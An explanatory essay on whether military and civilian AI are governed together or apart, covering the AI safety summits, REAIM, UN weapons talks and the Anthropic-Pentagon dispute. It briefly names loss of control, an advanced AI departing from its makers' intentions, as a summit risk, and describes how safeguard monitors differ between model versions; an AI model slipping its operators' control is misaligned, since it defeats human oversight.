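# Governing military and civilian AI together or apart: the debate over the AI safety summits

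## How civilian and military AI came to be discussed in separate forums

Since 2023, governments have discussed the risks of artificial intelligence in two sets of meetings. The AI safety summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued, under changing names, in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Their declared subject, at least at first, was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The other set covers military AI, meaning AI that armed forces use for any purpose from logistics to targeting. It includes the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also began in 2023, and a much older series of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

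The division between forums attracts attention because civilian and military AI mostly rely on the same technology. Many frontier models are dual-use, meaning they can serve both civilian and military purposes with little or no change. A model that can summarise a thousand documents is as useful to an intelligence officer as to a lawyer. People therefore disagree over whether holding two sets of meetings on one technology is sensible diplomacy or leaves a dangerous gap. That argument depends on what each forum's mandate covers, and some of the limits are vague.

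For the decade before 2023, diplomats who worried about AI and international security talked almost only about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, Boulanin's chapter in the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces how that changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on "giant" AI experiments. In July the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI, at the UK's initiative.

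Speakers at that meeting discussed civilian and military AI together, raising disinformation, the possibility that someone might use a chatbot to help build a biological weapon, and AI in nuclear command and control. Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI risks at all, and said that military AI belonged in the existing weapons talks. By the end of the year, governments had two new forums, each covering a different part of what the Council had discussed.

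### What the Bletchley summit was for

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short introduction last updated the day before the summit opened, set out the event's remit. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and adds some narrow AI systems (built for a single task) that have dangerous capabilities. The summit would focus on two kinds of risk. One was misuse, where a bad actor gets help from AI with, for example, a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system departs from the values and intentions its makers wanted it to follow.

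The government explained why it left some subjects off the summit's agenda. It wrote that misinformation, bias and mass automation were real concerns, but that other international processes and each country's domestic policy could handle them better, and the summit should not duplicate that work. The document does not list military AI among the subjects for the summit or among those to be handled elsewhere. The terms "military AI" and "defence" do not appear in it.

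The exclusion came from how the government defined the subject. One of the summit's stated aims was to combat misuse "by non-state actors". An army is a state actor, and if it uses a model for the purpose it bought it for, it is not obviously misusing it in the document's terms. This wording separates military from civilian AI only weakly, because other parts of the document are broader. It defines AI safety as preventing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from individuals to nations, which is broad enough to include war. Its first description of misuse mentions only "a bad actor", without adding that the actor must be private. Its category of loss of control is not restricted to civilian systems, so it would also cover a military frontier model that slipped out of its operators' control.

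The summit's results followed the same outline. The governments' joint statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control" as the main risks at the frontier, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of most concern. Its list of places where AI was already in use included housing, health, transport and justice, but not the armed forces. Delegates spent the first day in eight roundtables, which the chairs summarised in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). None dealt with military use. Four covered risks (misuse, sudden jumps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society), and four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

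*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a contemporary account by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also describes the misuse discussion as mainly about non-state actors. It adds that the cybersecurity discussion seemed limited to them too. In Washington, by contrast, many people working on AI and cybersecurity worried most about China.

Several people have described the UK's AI safety summit as excluding defence. In August 2023 the British MP Darren Jones predicted in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023) that the military side would be off the agenda if China came. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, a House of Lords debate of April 2024, Lord Holmes said that the summit "did not involve defence". Peter Burt of the campaign group Drone Wars UK went further, telling Computer Weekly that the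 summit had "explicitly ruled out" military applications. Boulanin also writes that the summit dealt only with civilian applications, and reports that observers saw this as an effort to avoid competing with existing talks, including those on military AI.

The summit papers support Holmes but not Burt's "explicitly". The scope document, the declaration and the roundtable summaries do not state that defence was off the agenda, though Burt may have had in mind something an official said elsewhere. The nearest thing to an official position came three months later, in the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). The committee had encouraged ministers to apply the Bletchley principles to AI in defence. Ministers replied that the principles were already "well aligned" with the Ministry of Defence's own approach, and that they would look at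 ways of applying them more explicitly. They also named the UN expert group on autonomous weapons as the most appropriate forum for negotiating on that subject, but did not explain why Bletchley had left out other military questions.

The second AI safety summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, kept to the subject of the first. According to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), discussions would address the potential capabilities of the most advanced models and build on the Bletchley Declaration. South Korea co-hosted that summit and, four months later, hosted the second REAIM summit, on military AI, also in Seoul.

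### The military forums

The oldest forum on military AI grew out of a 1981 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and since 2017 a group of governmental experts has led the work in Geneva. For 2024 to 2026, the group's task was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether the agreement would be binding.

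Their main standard is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which binds states whatever technology they use. It requires them, for instance, to distinguish combatants from civilians. In 2019 the group agreed that this law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

States disagree about where the group's mandate stops, as *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook. The group's title refers to "lethal" autonomous weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the few states that insist on keeping the word "lethal". Most others want to remove it, because weapons that only injure people or damage buildings might otherwise not be covered. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to require that a weapon can identify targets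 as well as select and attack them, because they fear that a looser definition would include guided missiles. Police use falls largely outside the group's focus on the law of war, and states welcomed the chance to discuss it at separate UN consultations in New York in May 2025.

Much military AI is not a weapon. Decision-support systems, for example, help people decide, perhaps by proposing targets, but do not use force themselves. The REAIM summits were set up to address this wider field. The Dutch parliament asked its government in 2021 to take a leading role in setting norms for military AI, and the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley. Boulanin says it was intended as a conversation about every military application, including command and control, logistics and maintenance, personnel management, and search and rescue.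 The organisers meant it to complement, not repeat, the expert talks on autonomous weapons. States that endorsed the closing call to action also backed a global commission to clarify how to define military AI and how armed forces could develop and deploy it responsibly.

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. The declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty. The State Department issued a version dated 9 November 2023, one week after the Bletchley summit closed, so American diplomats were promoting principles for military AI and for frontier AI in the same month, in separate documents.

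Military AI is also discussed in the UN General Assembly, where the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a resolution on it in December 2024. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on military uses other than autonomous weapons, which have their own series of resolutions, led by Austria. In his June 2025 report, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a dedicated process for military AI. The Assembly took a smaller step that December, scheduling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026.

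### The same line in European law and at the UN

The division between civilian and military AI predates the Bletchley summit, and lawmakers have stated it more plainly than the summit's hosts did. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The word "exclusively" is important because a dual-use model by definition also has civilian uses.

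The UN's formal separation of civilian and military AI is just as firm. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which sets the terms for two new bodies and confines both to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who write evidence-based reports on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without telling governments how to respond. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to compare approaches. Bruun and colleagues conclude that within the UN there is a "clear separation" between the governance of military uses and the problems that civilian AI poses.

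That is a fair description of the General Assembly's mandates, but it fits the Security Council less well. When South Korea convened a debate there in September 2025, members discussed misuse and loss of control, the two Bletchley categories, and South Korea also used the occasion to launch the REAIM commission's report. The Council's remit is peace and security, which both civilian and military models can threaten.

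### Where the line leaked

France renamed its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda beyond frontier risks to include access, jobs, energy use and the public interest. The main closing statement sets out six priorities, none of them military. But the summit also produced a second text, on 11 February 2025, the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems. This is the clearest case of overlap between the civilian and military forums, because the UN expert group is working on the same subject. The declaration was separate from the main statement, however, and did not add weapons to the mandate of the summit series.

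Guterres's 2025 report on military AI, in turn, mentions not only the Paris weapons declaration among the relevant initiatives but also the Bletchley Declaration, which does not refer to armed forces.

The Indian Army had a stall at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, by then called the AI Impact Summit. TRT World's *India AI summit spotlights military tech amid robot controversy* (2026) describes two of the exhibits. One detects when a driver is falling asleep. The other, X-Face, is a facial recognition system that can pick a person out of a large crowd even if they are wearing sunglasses or have grown a beard. The army's director of AI, Amit Mehna, said the stall was meant to show how military technology could serve civilian purposes, whereas most discussion of dual-use models is about civilian technology being put to military use.

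Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal then gave a keynote on behalf of the armed forces, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). He described a commander whose AI system recommended an immediate strike with high confidence. The commander hesitated, and the "enemy troops" turned out to be civilians being evacuated. Shinghal argued that AI systems built to cause harm should count as weapons, not software, and called for international rules on them modelled on the Geneva Conventions and the landmine treaty. The summit was part of the civilian series, but a stall and a speech don't commit any government to anything, and they are weaker evidence of a shift than the Paris text.

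In October 2025, the European Commission published its Apply AI strategy for spreading the use of AI through the economy. Defence is one of the strategy's 11 flagship sectors, with plans for AI in situational awareness and in command and control, and for highly secure computing infrastructure. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's traditional separation of military from civilian AI governance. The departure is limited to promoting AI, because the AI Act still regulates only civilian AI.

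Even the Global Dialogue has not kept strictly to its terms. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Guterres opened its first session in Geneva in July 2026, he appealed for global AI governance and again called for controls on autonomous weapons. Weapons were not among the four themes on the agenda, which covered opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The second session is due in New York in May 2027.

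## The case for keeping the summits civilian

Few people have argued outright that the AI safety summits should exclude military AI. Most of the case for separation comes from writing on related questions, such as which organisation should handle which problem or how to regulate weapons that rely on AI. Only the argument about attendance directly concerns the summits' agenda, and it is also the one that can best be checked against later events.

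### Getting China into the room

Darren Jones, who then chaired the House of Commons business committee, divided AI safety into economic risk and national security, and national security into a civil and a military part. In a piece for UKTN, he wrote that there was "little hope of global consensus" on the military part. He cited the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which had stalled, at times because the UK itself had blocked them. He predicted that military AI would be off the agenda if China attended the summit, because tensions between China and the United States and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy would make it too tricky to raise. If China stayed away, he thought some discussion would probably happen but settle nothing.

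Jones's argument implies, though he did not say so, that little is lost by leaving out military AI, because the summit would not have agreed on it anyway. But China's attendance mattered a great deal to him. According to UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones* (2023), he wanted a "club of the most advanced AI nations", modelled on the G7, that would include China and involve the technology companies. He said the summit should, at a minimum, agree on this. He thought a global regulator with enforcement powers was unlikely because the Americans would not accept one while they feared that China would ignore it.

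*Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit by Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, makes a more cautious case for inviting China. China's attendance was still uncertain. The former prime minister Liz Truss had urged Rishi Sunak to reconsider the invitation. China had accepted, but the United States had just tightened its export controls on advanced chips, and a last-minute withdrawal remained possible. The comment advised the government to persuade its critics that involving China mattered, while taking care over the risks. Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, was blunter at a Chatham House panel the week before. She said it would be "mad to leave China out", and that the real danger was a cosy room of American technology companies that already knew each other.

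A third Chatham House piece, *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), predicted that the summit would not produce a new regulatory framework and described the government's stated objectives as "relatively modest". It defined success as a shared understanding of the major risks and a process that continued after the event. It also said that any system of governance involves a trade-off between including everyone and moving quickly. Neither of the two written comments discusses military AI, but the organisers of a new forum who need rivals to return have a reason to avoid the subjects on which those rivals disagree most.

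A week after the summit, a minister told the Commons that sceptics had been wrong about China at every stage: it had attended, signed the same agreement as everyone else, and agreed to keep collaborating (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

It is less clear whether China attended because of the agenda. In October an MP asked how inviting China might affect national security, and the government's written answer, Scully's *China* (2023), described the summit as being about frontier risks. Scully came close to defending the invitation by pointing to the summit's narrow scope, but did not say that a broader scope would have kept China away.

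### Leaving each problem to a specialised body

A year after Bletchley, the French government asked outside experts what the Paris summit should do. Four researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, replied with *Guidance for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris* (Depp, Egan and colleagues, 2024), which makes two points useful to defenders of separate forums. They wanted existing bodies to handle AI within their own specific mandates, with the International Civil Aviation Organization covering aviation, for instance, and the World Health Organization covering health. The UN could then concentrate on questions that cut across fields. They also warned summit hosts against the "trap" of negotiating a single consensus statement, and preferred results that someone could check, such as agreed thresholds of computing power above which a model needs evaluation.

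The CNAS researchers did not argue for excluding military AI as such, but both points could be used to support doing so. The first suggests leaving weapons to the people who already negotiate about them. The second suggests that each added subject makes a common text harder to reach, and armed force would be a very contentious one. The researchers mentioned REAIM only as one of several venues that had produced plenty of statements. Some of what they wanted from the summits, including "red lines for AI use" and better ways of verifying what a model or a data centre is doing, would be just as relevant to armed forces.

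There is some evidence that specialised forums build expertise. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied. When he asked about other military uses of AI for his 2025 report, only 31 did. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that states have more capacity to deal with autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. Diplomats in Geneva had discussed those weapons for a decade. Bruun and colleagues also suggest that the General Assembly put its 2026 exchanges on military AI in Geneva to draw on that knowledge.

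The argument is weaker where no established body exists, as with military AI other than weapons. Unlike aviation, which has a permanent organisation with its own standards, this field had only the non-binding REAIM and American Political Declaration, and three days of informal talks at the UN.

### Separate rules for weapons, and protection for civilian research

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that weapons using modern AI need their own rules because they fail differently from older automated weapons. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, has a simple tracking function and behaves predictably. A targeting model trained on images of forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and its operators may be unable to tell why, or even to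 notice the error in time.

They propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two conditions. First, the system cannot work without machine learning and carries the risks specific to it, such as performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, the machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about using lethal force, whether or not a human supervises. These conditions therefore cover some decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

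To keep the rules current, the paper recommends a voluntary consortium of states, rather than a fixed treaty, to set and revise testing standards. Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so it would not have to disclose sensitive details. The consortium might work better as a separate body, because a civilian summit attended by companies and campaigners would be a poor place to work out how a targeting system should perform in combat.

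The other half of their argument is about protecting civilian science. Because so little separates civilian from military AI, governments that are unsure what a civilian advance means for security may restrict it as a precaution, by blocking publications or limiting researchers' travel. The authors also raise a legal danger, because the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes civilian objects lawful targets if they make an effective contribution to military action, and it is unclear how that applies to a data centre or model with both civilian and military users. They want universities and companies to disclose military funding and commit to keeping civilian and military staff, models and infrastructure apart.

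This is probably the best argument from principle for separation, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues were not writing about the AI safety summits. They want boundaries between research institutions, and a summit could cover both military and civilian AI without merging any laboratories. They also complain that AI researchers have been largely cut off from discussions about governing military AI, and they want researchers involved throughout. Separate forums make that harder if researchers mostly attend the civilian ones.

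### Building on the American declaration

Michael Depp, one of the four CNAS researchers, had argued earlier in 2024 that the United States should build on its Political Declaration on military AI. He made the case in CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), an article for the national security site Lawfare. No other country publicly signed on when the United States released the first version in February 2023, but more than 50 joined the version it released around the time of Bletchley. Over half were European, but they also included Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. Depp wanted more signatories, above all the most important missing American military allies. He also wanted a new consensus on nuclear weapons, since the United States had dropped the first draft's nuclear norms.

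If a separate military initiative could grow from one supporter to more than 50 in nine months, there was a practical reason to keep it out of a summit where it would compete with other topics for attention. Depp did not make that comparison, and he mentioned the AI safety summit only as the occasion for a "deluge" of policy documents, so his article supports separation by implication at most.

The momentum also depended heavily on Washington. After the third REAIM summit in February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States was stepping back from leadership on military AI. They suggested that REAIM take over some of the training and assistance "previously done" under the American declaration.

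### The record of signatures and votes

If Jones was right about participation, the great powers should have signed civilian texts more readily than military ones. The table shows what the United States and China did. The UN and Paris results come from Bruun and colleagues, and the 2024 REAIM figures come from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The first count for 2026 comes from Pandey's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (2026). The later count comes from the list of endorsing states in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

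| Date | Text | Subject | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | REAIM call to action | Military AI | More than 50 states | Signed | Signed |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Frontier AI | 28 states and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Sept 2024 | REAIM blueprint | Military AI | 61 of 96 states present | Signed | Did not sign |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit's main statement | Civilian AI | 62 states, the African Union and the EU | Did not sign | Signed |
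| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | Military AI | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Against | Abstained |
| Feb 2026 | REAIM pathways document | Military AI | 35 of 85 states present, later 45 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

China's record fits the argument fairly well. It signed at Bletchley and Paris and declined the last two REAIM documents, although it had signed the first one six months before Jones wrote, so a military subject alone was not enough to stop it. The forum may matter too. The Asia Pacific Foundation notes that China prefers UN-led processes to those it regards as dominated by the West, which would help explain why it declined the REAIM blueprint but did not oppose the UN resolution on military AI. The foundation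 also reports a suspicion that China wanted to stay free to compete with the United States in building AI into its armed forces.

The American record fits this argument badly, because a change of administration explains it much better than the subject of each text does. The United States signed the first two REAIM documents and the Bletchley Declaration under one administration. The next administration refused both the civilian statement in Paris and the military one in A Coruña, and joined Russia in voting against both UN resolutions. It also rejected the UN's new Global Dialogue, which covers only civilian AI and which the General Assembly had created without a vote. Bruun and colleagues give the change of administration as one likely reason the United States voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons after supporting the previous year's.

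Britain's choices are even harder to reconcile with the argument. Britain started the AI safety summits, yet it refused to sign the civilian Paris statement, citing national security and "global governance", and endorsed the military REAIM document a year later. A civilian scope did not guarantee agreement. The Paris result looks more like what the CNAS researchers had warned about less than three months earlier, when they advised against negotiating a single statement at all.

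REAIM has declined, though by less than the first count suggested. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that 40 states had endorsed the document by 26 February 2026, and the Spanish ministry's later list has 45. That is still well short of 61, and RSIS doubted whether there would be a fourth summit. Military AI may not be the main cause of the decline. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn likewise blame wider geopolitical divisions and note that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in 2024.

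They advised carrying on anyway, arguing that the middle powers that started and hosted REAIM, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, should not worry too much about whether the United States and China take part. Armed forces are already adopting AI and want to know how to use it safely. A separate forum can help them with that even if the two largest military powers ignore it, although it can do little about what those two build.

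### What happened in Geneva in 2026

The talks that Jones cited as evidence in 2023 reached their deadline in November 2026, when the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to decide what should follow the expert group's mandate. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the meeting agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see it less favorably.

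Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the final night. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not a neutral witness. By his account, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol earlier in the week. At about two in the morning, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. The convention works by consensus, so a single government could block an agreement that all the others supported.

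Someone who favours civilian summits can argue that Bletchley would have gone the way that night did if weapons had been on the agenda. I think the comparison is only partly valid.

Each government can choose whether to sign the declarations from the AI safety summits, so a single objector could not have blocked the text for the rest. The greater danger would have been the one Jones had in mind, that China would refuse to come, or that the hosts would spend their two days on a dispute and make no progress on the risks they had set out to discuss. That was a serious reason to leave weapons out of a first meeting when it was uncertain who would attend.

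The same record also supports a less favourable reading. Because military AI had its own forums, the United States and China could send small delegations to A Coruña and sign nothing without losing standing in the civilian talks. If one summit had covered both subjects, neglecting the military one might have damaged that standing. This is more plausible for China, which has been active in civilian AI diplomacy and in 2025 proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, than for the United States, which was willing to reject the civilian texts as well. The signatures cannot settle which reading is right, because none of these civilian texts included military commitments.

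## The case that the separation left a gap

Critics of separate forums fault the civilian texts for containing no military commitments. Rules that depend on who is using a model work well enough if each model has one kind of user, but a general-purpose model has many kinds. If the civilian forums leave military uses of such a model to the military forums, and the military forums concentrate on systems built for armed forces, some of those uses may not get proper attention in either.

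*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a SIPRI report by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), describes this gap at the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. Its negotiators largely left out how someone could turn civilian AI into a weapon, because military uses were beyond the Compact's scope. Meanwhile, the autonomous weapons talks and the REAIM summits stayed "laser-focused" on AI in the military domain.

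The authors worked from published sources and from events they held between 2022 and 2025, among them six closed-door roundtables with companies. More than 200 experts contributed. That is a good way to learn which dangers people in the field have in mind, though it can't show how much harm the gap has done. They sort the dangers by how they come about:

- **Misuse** is when someone deliberately uses a technology in a way its makers did not intend and would find harmful. The Chinese drone maker DJI opposes any weaponisation of its products, yet armies have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.
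- **Accidents** happen when the intended use of a system has harmful effects that nobody intended, either because the system fails or because it works as designed and has side effects.
- **Structural risks** come from the progress of AI in general. The countries with the best AI could pull ahead in research, for example, and use that lead to modernise their arsenals.

This definition of misuse depends on what the maker intended. A DJI drone that drops a grenade is being misused, but it would not be if DJI had sold it to an army for that purpose. Likewise, a defence ministry is not misusing a model that a company sold it for intelligence work. If the model makes an ordinary error in that work, the error is an accident, which fits neither of the Bletchley summit's two main categories, misuse and loss of control, well.

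Boulanin and colleagues want developers to look for such risks in their own work and governments to make them do it more consistently, since small companies commonly said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. They also ask international organisations to coordinate better, so that "institutional silos" do not hold back the effort, but they don't propose merging the forums.

Bree Megivern criticised the AI safety summits directly in an article for the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, a month after the 2024 Seoul summit. The delegates had committed to a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. But they "did not address the elephant in the room", which was military AI, and Megivern thought AI safety efforts would be ineffective without rules for it. The article's main evidence was Lavender, an AI system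 that Israel used in its Gaza offensive. Lavender is a good reason to regulate military AI, but it is weaker evidence that the summits should have had military AI on their agenda. It is a specialised military system, so a summit on frontier AI could have discussed every military use of general-purpose models without covering it.

### One model under two sets of rules

When a company first puts a general-purpose model on the market, civil rules apply. In Europe, the AI Act covers the model because it is not exclusively military. In the United States, federal arrangements with developers are mostly voluntary, according to the Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*. Nobody has a reason yet to check whether the model can tell a soldier from a farmer carrying a tool, because the company isn't selling it for that.

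Next, a safety institute tests the model. If it follows the Bletchley agenda, it will check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether the model could escape its operators' control. The institute could do these tests well without learning how often the model mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier.

The institute may also have tested a different version from the one the armed forces will use. Anthropic, for instance, makes separate "Claude Gov" models for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a case discussed below, describes how the safeguards differ. Ordinary Claude's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in, while Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't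 see.

Once a defence ministry buys the model, procurement rules and security checks apply. These can be strict. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. But such checks are mainly meant to protect secrets and networks, so a model can pass them and still be bad at picking targets. The seller may limit how the buyer uses the model, but may be unable to enforce the limit. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

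Finally, an analyst asks the model to propose targets from intercepted messages and drone footage, and an officer approves each strike. International humanitarian law applies in full, including its ban on strikes that would do excessive civilian harm. It is less clear whether anyone has to examine the software beforehand. Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new "weapons, means or methods of warfare" for legality. Rosen (2024) points out in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* that decision-support systems would not necessarily need this review. A government could choose whether to read "means or methods" broadly enough to include them.

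The rules may also depend on who employs the analyst. States that endorse the American Political Declaration undertake to have "their military organizations" adopt its principles. Rosen, a former White House official, concludes that intelligence agencies outside the military, such as the CIA or Israel's Mossad, have no obligation under it, even if they use AI to identify targets for the armed forces. The Mossad example matters less because Israel had not endorsed the declaration. But if a CIA analyst and an army analyst put the same request to the same model, the declaration's principles would cover only the army analyst.

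Both gaps are in the military rules. A joint summit would not have closed them unless its members had also rewritten those rules. Rosen's own remedy was to widen the Political Declaration to cover all defence-related uses of AI.

The United States has tried to fill part of this gap with internal rules. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum that dealt with frontier models and their military and intelligence uses together. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses and required extra safeguards for "high-impact" ones, but agencies could waive the safeguards. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, asked experts about the memorandum. Rosen objected that an intelligence community in charge of its own waivers would be "grading its own homework". Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, called national security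 AI a "double black box", because the algorithm is opaque and the agencies that use it work in secret. She noted that the memorandum did not require agencies to report anything to Congress.

The last step of the example is close to what reporters have described. In the Lawfare article *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the American campaign against Iran. The military was using it through the Maven Smart System, built by the defence contractor Palantir.

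### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company gave military customers looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

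In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had written surveillance law before AI changed what was possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* cites a press account that the demand followed Anthropic's questions about how the Pentagon was using Claude. It also cites reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That operation can't have started the dispute, because the court record dates the demand to autumn 2025.

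On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. He met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February, called their concerns "understandable", and said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave them until 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert defence systems, or treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

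Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic in early March. Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* quoted an analyst who expected removing Claude to be "painful" because the armed forces had built it deeply into their systems.

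Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy. After a public backlash, it added that nobody should intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August a court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misused the first statute. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority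 thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that a company does not become a supply chain risk under the statute by being open about the limits it enforces.

The California ruling was still in effect at that point. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the full court has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases. The judges are deciding whether the government may blacklist a supplier, not which military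 uses of a frontier model are acceptable.

The dispute supports the critics' claim that a gap exists. Whether an AI system may select and attack targets without a human is the central question in the UN weapons talks, which resumed in Geneva on 2 March, three days after Trump's order. *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris the day the talks resumed, connects the dispute to them. It adds that Anthropic did not reject autonomous weapons in principle and only wanted them kept within safe and reliable technical limits. A company and a defence ministry were therefore negotiating much the same question as the diplomats, but on terms that would cover only one customer.

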